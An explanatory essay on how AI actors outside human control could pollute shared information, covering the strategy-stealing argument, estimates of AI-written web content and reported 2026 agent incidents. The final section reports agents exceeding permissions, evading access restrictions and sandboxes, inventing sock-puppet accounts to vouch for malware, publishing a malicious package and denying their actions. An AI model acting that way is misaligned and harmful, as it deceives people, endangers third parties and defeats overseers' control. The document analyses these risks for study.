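# How AI actors outside human control could pollute shared information, and whether it can be fenced off

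## Why dividing up resources does not divide up information

The epistemic commons is the public information, and the trust in it, that all parties use to form beliefs. It includes newspapers, encyclopaedias, scientific papers, product reviews and forum threads. AI systems draw on it too, because developers train language models on vast amounts of public text and many of those models search the web before they answer. Information pollution means adding content that makes the commons less reliable or harder to use for everybody else. People did this long before computers. Generative AI has made it much cheaper, and has also raised the less familiar possibility that an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users do not share, might pollute the commons when no human could readily stop it.

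Information is a problem for one argument for worrying less about AI systems outside human control. The argument is that such a system might start out small, and if humans keep nearly all the land, money and computers, perhaps they also keep nearly all the influence over what happens next. A theorem supports this argument.

### The 99-to-1 argument

The best-known form of the argument is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, and asks whether humans should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The argument that they should draws on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*, a forum post that proves two theorems about how much a coalition can guarantee itself.

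In Taylor's setting, players each choose an action, and a rule then divides "shares" among them. The game is "unit-sum", meaning that no share is negative and the shares always add up to one. It is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares, so no player's position gives them an advantage. Suppose the human coalition is at least *k* times as large as the AI's, for some whole number *k*, and the humans know the AI's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks its actions. The humans can then do the following.

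1. They split into *k* groups, each the same size as the AI's coalition. Any players left over do whatever they like.
2. Each group independently draws its actions from the AI's own policy.
3. There are now *k* + 1 groups playing in exactly the same way, so by symmetry each expects the same share, *e*.
4. The shares add up to one, so (*k* + 1)*e* is at most 1. The AI gets at most 1/(*k* + 1), and the humans keep at least *k*/(*k* + 1).

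With 99% against 1%, *k* is 99 and the humans keep at least 99%.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems. Because *k* has to be a whole number, a coalition with 60% of the players can make only one copy of a 40% opponent, so it is guaranteed a half, not 60%. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that this bound is sharp, so in some symmetric games a majority does get less than its proportional share. Taylor was more worried about the copying. In real life the right move depends on one's circumstances (buying up the land around a port makes sense for someone who lives near it), so an "action" has to mean something like a way of turning those circumstances into resources. Taylor did not think it was obvious how to interpret another agent's policy in that way.

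Christiano called the missing premise the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that the humans can decide later what to use it for. They don't need to watch the AI and imitate it, because they have AI systems of their own. If those systems are aligned (they try to do what their users want) and as capable as the unaligned AI, they can search for strategies by the same methods and should find equally good ones.

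Actors with different goals could plausibly make the same investments when they are gathering money. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when the AI turns its resources into paperclips and the utilitarian turns its own into something good.

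### Two ways that persuasion breaks it

Christiano went through eleven ways the assumption could fail and still came out thinking it mostly true. Two of the eleven concern information.

He called one of them "persuasion as fragility". An aligned AI serves what some person or group wants, so an attacker can redirect it by changing what they want, without having to outfight the AI or seize its computers. The AI will then work competently and loyally towards the new goal. However large the human share of resources is, its use depends on what people want, so it remains open to this attack. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal of its own does not have this weakness, because it serves no human whom an attacker could persuade.

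The other failure, "asymmetric persuasion", would remain even if both sides had minds to attack. Some values may be easier to spread than others. Suppose a simple, flattering message travels further than a qualified one. Then people who hold the qualified view cannot get the same result by copying their opponent's campaign and substituting their own message, because the campaign's success depended on its message. Taylor's proof requires a game in which swapping the players does not change the result, so it does not apply here. Carlsmith also lists persuasion asymmetries among the ways the assumption might fail, along with moral constraints, since a competitor that is willing to lie has options that an honest side will not copy at any budget. These arguments concern what could happen, and the experiments on AI persuasion are needed to judge how large the asymmetry is in practice.

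Christiano proposed letting people talk only in tightly controlled settings, so that hostile messages never reach the people whose wishes steer the AI. He doubted that people would accept this. People learn most of what they know from strangers, chance encounters and unvetted sources, so anyone who gave these up would be safer from manipulation but would know much less.

A later dispute reaches a similar conclusion from the other premise, that the shares always add up to one. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives a small counterexample. Players A and B compete, and at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A goes first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise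 causes the disaster. If A passes, B gets the same choice, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. If B gets a turn, it will press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 beats 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same moves available, but A loses because it cares more about avoiding the disaster.

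Dai had technological races in mind, but polluted information seems to fit the example rather well. A party that depends on a trustworthy public record cannot answer a flood of forgeries with a flood of its own, because it would be wrecking the thing it wants to keep. (An unaligned AI may need reliable information too, which would give it some reason to hold back. It might also just keep clean copies for itself.)

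Ryan Greenblatt defended strategy-stealing in a reply to Dai. He thought that if alignment were fully solved, the contest would be mostly unit-sum, at least for people who care chiefly about long-run resources. But he allowed that strategy-stealing might require aggressive and undesirable acts of self-defence, such as staying in a "biobunker" while limiting "any memetic exposure to the outside world", that is, contact with ideas that spread from mind to mind.

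Christiano closes with a different reply, that a majority can stop a minority outright and so does not have to match what it does. Taylor's other theorem gives this some formal support by showing that majorities can sometimes do far better than their proportional share. In a game that rewards only the players who choose the most popular action, a majority coalition can privately agree on an action at random. Outsiders will rarely guess it, so the majority takes almost everything.

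This reply is strong against a rival with a known address and visible assets, but much weaker against an anonymous publisher. To stop a minority, a majority has to know whom to stop and agree that stopping it is right, and people rely on public information to judge both. An AI that writes under ten thousand names is hard to single out, and a campaign that splits the majority works before any vote is held. Carlsmith also warns that the control needed to keep dangerous competitors from arising could itself become totalitarian, or just stagnant.

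### What kind of commons this is

The Consilience Project's glossary entry *Epistemic Commons* defines the term as the public and private spaces where people try to understand issues together, along with the norms and institutions that support them. It describes all of this as a public resource that everyone shapes. The underlying idea appears earlier in Hess and Ostrom's *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), which treated information as a common-pool resource, the category in which economists put fisheries and pastures. Peter Levine summarises their scheme as dividing a knowledge commons into three components: artifacts such as articles and web pages, facilities such as libraries and computers, and the ideas themselves.

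Ideas differ from a pasture because reading an article leaves it intact for other readers, while grass eaten by one cow is gone for the rest. Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that whoever receives an idea from him gains instruction without lessening his own. In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Rufus Pollock accepts the analogy with older commons, which Hess and Ostrom had extended to "pollution" of the web, but insists that knowledge is fundamentally different.

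Facilities do wear out, or at least reach capacity. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. By April 2025, automated crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic, and bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had grown by half since January 2024. The articles were unharmed, but the servers struggled to serve human readers at peak times.

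A community's capacity to check information is also limited. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that a community's filters work only while, roughly, the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can manage. Suppose a field can properly check 10,000 papers a year and receives 8,000. If submissions rise to 40,000, three quarters of them go unchecked, even if the new papers are no worse on average than the old ones. Ma argues that the months of skilled work needed to write a plausible paper used to provide some filtering. AI has removed much of that work without making checking comparably easier.

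Under the 99-to-1 division, suppose the party with 1% of resources spends all of it on generating plausible documents, and the party with 99% spends all of it on checking them. If checking a document takes more than 99 times the resources of making one, the larger party cannot keep up. This rough calculation assumes that the defender has to examine every document, when it could check samples or ignore unknown publishers altogether. On the other hand, it also assumes that one check serves everybody, and Ma points out that each new reader or reviewer who wants to verify a paper has to do the work again. Greater wealth does help the defender, but how much it helps depends on how many times more resources it takes to check a document than to make one.

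A border does not help much either. A fence around a farm keeps out other people's cattle, and a guarded data centre keeps out intruders, but neither affects what the people inside read. A page on a rented server looks the same to readers among the 99% as it does to readers under the AI's rule, if there are any. An owner who wanted protection from it would need a boundary filter, a process that decides which outside content may come in, which is different from a fence and harder to build.

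The commons can also decline without pollution if people stop contributing. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study that found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar modeled this kind of withdrawal in a 2026 economics paper, in which people rely on AI and no longer replenish public knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of that model, disputes several of its assumptions, including that AI cannot produce general knowledge, but accepts the underlying externality as credible. The two problems compound each other, because a forum with fewer human regulars has fewer people to notice false information.

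### What pollutes it, and who does the polluting

It helps to separate three pollutants, because each defeats a different defence.

**False content**, such as a forged photograph, an invented citation or a fake news report, is the familiar kind of pollution. In principle, a checker with enough time can catch it. Noroozian and colleagues observe that synthetic content, meaning anything produced by a generative model, often looks polished even when it contains serious errors. Finding those errors therefore takes time, which small groups such as the editors of minority-language encyclopaedias do not have.

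Manipulative content can be true in every sentence, and defences that only check whether claims are true will miss it. For example, if ten trials tested a drug and only four found that it worked, an article that accurately describes those four and omits the rest will mislead its readers, but a fact-checker will find nothing to correct. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that language models can influence people's decisions by choosing what to reveal, without deceiving anyone, and that revealing part of the information often persuades better than revealing all or none of it.

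**Abundant synthetic content** can do harm through its quantity, even when it is neither false nor manipulative, by making good material harder to find and using up the time of people who check it. Ma therefore includes negligent and low-effort work under "epistemic pollution", and gives examples from science. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles in computer science to pass peer review before it would host them, because generative AI had made such articles so quick to write. An analysis reported in *Nature* found that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Outside science, *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) had already described derivative books and fake travel guides on Amazon and AI-made pictures in image search. It also took up the comparison with a tragedy of the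 commons, in which users' small individual gains add up to a loss for all.

Many items belong under more than one of these headings. Fake travel guides, for example, are both false and numerous.

Different sources of pollution respond to different kinds of pressure, so they also need separating. Most documented pollution comes from people using AI tools. These people usually want money or votes, and they have bank accounts, reputations and legal addresses. The paper mills and citation farms Ma describes exist because institutions reward publication counts, and they would shrink if those rewards did.

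AI agents can also exceed their instructions. For example, an agent asked to promote a product might open fifty accounts to praise it. Offering the operator less money may not prevent this, because the operator never wanted the accounts. But the operator can usually find the agent and switch it off.

An unaligned AI with lasting resources of its own would have no such operator. It could pay for its own computing and replace accounts as platforms closed them, and its publishing would not need to earn anything. Christiano's thought experiment describes this kind of actor. None of the empirical work described above observed one, and the studies of peer review, Wikimedia and Amazon concern people and companies. The mechanism carries over to an unaligned AI, since anyone can publish and checking a text takes more work than writing it. Claims about how much such a system would publish, or for how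 long, are extrapolation.

Polluted content can reach other AI systems through training or retrieval. In training, a developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. Whatever the model absorbed stays in it until someone retrains or alters it, even if the original page is deleted. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A page published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon, and can stop doing so once the page comes down. Damage through training is therefore slower to arrive and harder to undo. Noroozian and colleagues note that once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, there is no effective way to make the copies unlearn something. Both routes can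 also create feedback loops, since models write some of the text that later models learn from or look up. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) counts these loops, between people and AI and between one AI and another, among the main ways AI could damage collective knowledge, because they narrow the range of material that people and machines draw on.

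## How much of the public web is written by AI

The strength of these feedback loops depends partly on how much of the web AI has already written. Estimates published in 2026 range from 10% of web pages to about half of new articles. They vary mostly because the studies count different things, and partly because of detectors, the programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text.

### Old pages and new pages

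Common Crawl, a nonprofit, scans the public web roughly once a month and publishes each scan as an open archive, which developers use to train language models. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 scans made between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They estimate that 23.6% of such pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

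The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, used the same archive and got a much lower figure. Its study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 scans through an AI-text detector called Open Pangram. The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 scan, but many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the detector flagged 35%.

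Pew Research Center's 10% figure covers all pages that a visitor might find today, while its 35% figure covers only pages added since late 2022. The two are consistent if about a quarter of the July pages were new, assuming that the detector wrongly flags about 1% of older pages. However, Pew could date only the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a date in their code, and it cautions that these are not a random subset of the web. If well over a quarter of the pages were new, the undated new pages must contain less AI text than the dated ones.

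In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found that roughly 35% of newly published websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled English pages from the Internet Archive by the month each page first appeared there, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each page. The match with Pew is weaker support than it looks because Pew's figure covers everything published since late 2022, while this one covers only the latest months of a sample that ended a year earlier. Both studies also used detectors from the same company, Pangram, which may make similar mistakes.

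Graphite, a search-marketing firm, reported an even higher share. According to a summary by Visokay and colleagues, it found that nearly half of new English-language articles were primarily AI-generated, and that this share stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Graphite's figure is higher even though "primarily AI-generated" is a stricter test than "AI-assisted". This may be because Graphite counted only articles, which are easy to produce with a chatbot, unlike a shop's opening hours or a list of products.

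The AI-written share of the whole web can rise while the share among new pages stays level. Suppose that sites replace a quarter of all pages each year and that half of the new pages are machine-written. A web that starts with no machine-written pages will be 12.5% machine-written after one year and about 22% after two. Growth slows in this example, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. Part of the speed-up is expected, because new pages contained much less AI text in 2023 than in 2025. The rest may reflect differences in the pages the two studies counted, or detectors missing text from newer models.

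*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) instead counts whole websites whose informational prose is mostly machine-written. It classified a site only if 15 suitable pages from it were available, because errors on single pages tend to average out when a classifier considers many pages together. In tests on sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. It classed 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in Common Crawl in late 2022 as mostly machine-written, and 20.9% of those that first appeared between January and July 2026. *DeGenTWeb* treats these two shares as lower bounds, since its detector misses text from the newest models.

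| Study | Pages or sites counted | What counts as AI text | Corrected for detector errors | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | Yes | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited | No | 35% |
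| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | No | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Primarily generated | For false alarms only | Nearly half |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived January to July 2026 | Most of the site's prose | No | At least 20.9% |

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Detectors miss some machine-written pages and flag some human ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly lets pass. The share of all pages that it flags is therefore

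flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 pages, and a detector has an invented sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 95%. It flags 140 of the 200 AI pages and 40 of the 800 human ones, or 18% of all pages. The formula gives (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%, the true share. But if a researcher wrongly believed that the specificity was 90%, the same flags would give 0.08 / 0.60, or about 13%, which is a third too low.

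Visokay and colleagues use the same logic in a larger statistical model, in which specificity can vary by language, text length, domain type and position in the web's link network. To measure false alarms, they ran their detectors on 30 scans from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, so they treated nearly every flag as a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those scans and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular domains, so features of a site's template probably triggered many of them.

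Sensitivity was harder to measure, because nobody has a labelled collection of AI pages from the open web. The team used test collections of text whose origin was known and excluded those that overlapped with a detector's training material. This lowered Open Pangram's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from about 90% to about 73%. Sensitivity is in the formula's denominator, so the higher figure would have understated the AI share by roughly a fifth. In other languages, the detector caught only 36% of the machine-written test texts.

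The correction still depends on an assumption about the years since 2021, for which no clean comparison exists. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2023, AI may be writing more, or the detector may be making more mistakes, for instance because people have begun to write like chatbots. Visokay and colleagues assume that each detector's error rates changed once, when the period of generative AI began, and then stayed constant. In a small pilot, they let specificity keep drifting, and the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data were not enough to determine which version was right. Their published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% leaves out this uncertainty, so it is much too narrow.

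Their second detector, Binoculars, does not help very much either. It classifies a text by how predictable it is to language models. It detected between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the test collections, but it seems to have been barely better than chance on real web pages. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The headline estimate therefore depends largely on Open Pangram.

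Pew's 10% came from the same detector, which makes the gap between the studies more puzzling. Language cannot explain it, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI text, against 17.0% of pages with no English. Part of the gap arises because they excluded pages with little text and separated the main text from menus and footers. They calculate that without those steps, the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. The cutoff for flagging a page may explain some of the remaining gap, since Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in Pew's study.

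The rise in AI-written text is better established than its share of the web, and word counts support it without any detector. Bestvater and colleagues found that, in pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and early 2026. A list of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency. Almost all of the increase in those words had happened by early 2024, while em dashes increased mainly in 2025 and 2026. Differences in writing style between successive models could explain the timing.

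### Where the text sits

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site. The top group has roughly 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% in the bottom group, which is mostly small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. The two least-connected groups hold about 70% of all pages and account for nearly 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain very little of this pattern.

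A domain's PageRank can also be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Over the whole period, the top group held 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of this visitor's time. The visitor should see a smaller share of AI text than the overall 24%, which is the share a language model developer would get by sampling pages evenly from the archive.

Government and university sites have less AI text than commercial ones in both studies of the whole stock of web pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Pew's uncorrected figures for early 2026 are about 9% for .com, 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov. The last figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, and false alarms could easily account for so few. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text has also grown on government and university sites,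 but the growth began later and has been slower.

Many people reach pages through a search engine, where well-connected sites give less protection. He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the first ten results led to a site that was mostly machine-written. Such sites made up 13.6% of the sites in the results that could be classified by the method. Bing ranked them almost as high as the others. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for other sites.

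### Whether the text is worse

A large AI share would matter less if the text were as good as what it displaced. Dolezal and colleagues compared the AI share in each month's sample with several measures of quality, including variety. To measure variety, they turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the texts were on average. Pages were more similar in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47), and AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were. But both similarity scores were close to zero (0.07 for AI pages and 0.05 for human pages, on a scale where identical texts score 1), so two randomly chosen AI pages still had very little in common.

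The tone differed more sharply. AI pages scored about twice as high as human ones on a measure of positive sentiment, and pages were more cheerful overall in months with more AI text. The paper presents these results as a narrowing of online discussion. The models probably contributed to the difference, but some of it could come from the kinds of page involved.

Machine-written sites are more often commercial, and sales copy was already upbeat and repetitive before chatbots existed. The AI share also rose almost steadily over the period, so anything else that changed steadily would correlate with it too.

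The same study found no sign that the web had become less accurate. The correlation between the AI share and the rate of factually incorrect statements was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant. Writing style did not become measurably more uniform either. Most of the American adults the researchers surveyed believed the opposite on both points.

The accuracy result is weak evidence of safety because the test compared monthly averages over only 33 months. With 33 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to pass the usual threshold for significance, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. Averaging over all pages makes an effect even harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the statements on human pages and 4% of those on AI pages are false. When AI pages make up 35% of the total, the overall rate is only 2.7%, and ordinary monthly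 variation could conceal the increase. A count of false statements would also miss pages that mislead by omission.

### Who publishes it

Money explains much of the growth. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the others. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics. The largest group with a single identifiable owner was 18 sites that shared one advertising account. They had more than 290,000 posts in total, on subjects such as recipes and home decoration, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites carried no advertisements but linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings.

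These are people using AI tools, sometimes dishonestly. None of the studies looked for an AI system publishing without permission, and their methods could not have identified one. A detector responds to the wording of a page, so it would treat a clinic's accurate advice and an unauthorised agent's propaganda alike if the same model had written both. It would also not flag a lie that a person had typed. The figures therefore measure machine authorship, not how much of the text is deceptive or was published outside human control.

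The 18 sites show how much one owner can publish with these tools. Concluding that an AI without an owner could do the same is an extrapolation, but a fairly small one if the AI had money for hosting and access to a capable model. Its output might be hard to count. When He and Govindan built 67 test sites with an updated commercial website builder in September 2026, their usual detector caught none of them. A commercial detector caught all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the detector that failed.

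## AI agents that publish or deceive without authorisation

The evidence on AI systems that publish without permission comes from reports of individual incidents, most of them from 2026. They concern AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Several agents posted unapproved material on public sites, and one invented people to vouch for its material. The agents in the best-documented cases ran in tests that people could stop, so none of those agents was lastingly outside human control. These incidents are still the closest anyone has come to observing the behaviour Christiano warns about.

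### Invented supporters on GitHub

The most elaborate deception took place in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find protected data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, gave the agents open internet access, and switched off the filters developers normally use to block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

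The worst episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. The agent was running Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. As SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains, it found a real developer whose email domain also appeared in records inside the test network, and it wrongly concluded that infecting this developer's software would give it control of its target. The agent opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it, and submitted a change to one of the developer's projects, myNetwork. It presented the change as a fix for a crash, but the change contained code for installing malware.

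Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and warned the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The agent altered the malicious code and argued with Demir. It then used a second account, which it had also created, to pose as an ordinary user who had checked the code and found it safe. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look like independent feedback. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his own finding. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

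The agent also emailed two developers under invented names and hid instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in a bug report. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

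A single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 actions, so the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one run in five. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The one-in-five rate probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start doing this by itself, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

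### A package that machines trusted

Another Mythos 5 agent wrote a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the agent's task was to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The agent found setup instructions for the company's employees that included installing a package that did not exist, and it gave its malicious package that name.

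The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials and used them to get into more of the company's systems. These machines installed packages from a shared registry without a person reading them first, so the agent did not have to persuade anyone.

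Early in the run, the agent reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic judged this and two related incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and settings around the model). Anthropic later became less sure. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a survey of 18 incidents, reports that by September the company considered the model's reasoning biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation. In follow-up experiments, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

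Such behaviour is rare across all test runs but much more frequent in the situations where it has occurred. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems (about one in 23,500). A later review found a fourth incident. But when Anthropic recreated the incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. The overall rate is therefore low mainly because few runs put a model in that situation, and it gives little reassurance about a model that does end up there.

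### Accurate content, posted against instructions

Unauthorised content can also be true. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a real improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post results publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its result on GitHub.

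OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by another AI system, Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The result was accurate, so reading it harmed nobody, but the case is relevant to pollution because closing the post achieved little once people and another model had used its content. A false result might have spread less, since contestants can run a training method and see whether it works, but people can't test most of what they read online in this way.

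In one case surveyed by Lemieux and Abouzeid, an OpenAI model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it. Anyone who followed the citation would have found the model's own material rather than an independent source. Lemieux and Abouzeid are confident that the model did this but rate the explanation of why as weak. They also describe OpenAI agents that shared files through public hosts against instructions. During a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset.

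### Cases with less certain authorship

Only one of the survey's 18 incidents involved an agent in ordinary use. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, software for operating personal AI agents, proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A maintainer closed the proposal, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. An anonymous operator later came forward. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore have low confidence both that the agent acted autonomously and in any account of its reasons. A person may have directed the attack, or may have set up the agent with an aggressive manner and left it running. Because there is no way to tell which happened, the case is weak evidence of independent retaliation.

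Others became public only through the press. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. The phrase covers many kinds of behaviour, so the total does not show how many notices concerned publishing.

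In October, AI agents from Trajectory Labs, a research company, contacted people under false pretences. AndreyEx's Russian-language account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, says the researchers gave the agents the deliberately impossible task of getting official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark the problems supposedly came from. Epoch AI opened a channel for agents to write to its staff and received 487 messages in three hours. Some agents posed as employees, which Trajectory Labs says it had not told them to do. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could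 not confirm this. The messages went to a small group of employees, so the case involved deception but not publication.

The November reports concern finished products and a different problem, access to private data. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's Muse read an employee's private messages and that xAI's Grok Bot repeatedly tried to open accounts at a security company, then denied doing so. As far as these reports show, neither agent published anything.

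Public reports give few of the details needed to establish who or what was responsible. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies disclosed the incidents a median of 70 days after the first action. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version.

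### How much the test conditions explain

A more sceptical reading is that these episodes were short and that people's choices had made them likely. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, since AISI had given them access to the open internet and removed the safety filters. After OpenAI agents got into government databases, Higgins (2026) argued more broadly in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that nobody seemed to have restricted them from doing so, and that the word "rogue" excuses the company.

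Controlled experiments give this reading some support. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and paired each with a copy that lacked only the supposed cause. In one pair, a coding agent's tests used a live company database in the rebuilt incident and a temporary one in the copy. Five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% of runs without the supposed cause. Of the 72 incidents that had done real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, only an agent that missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models.

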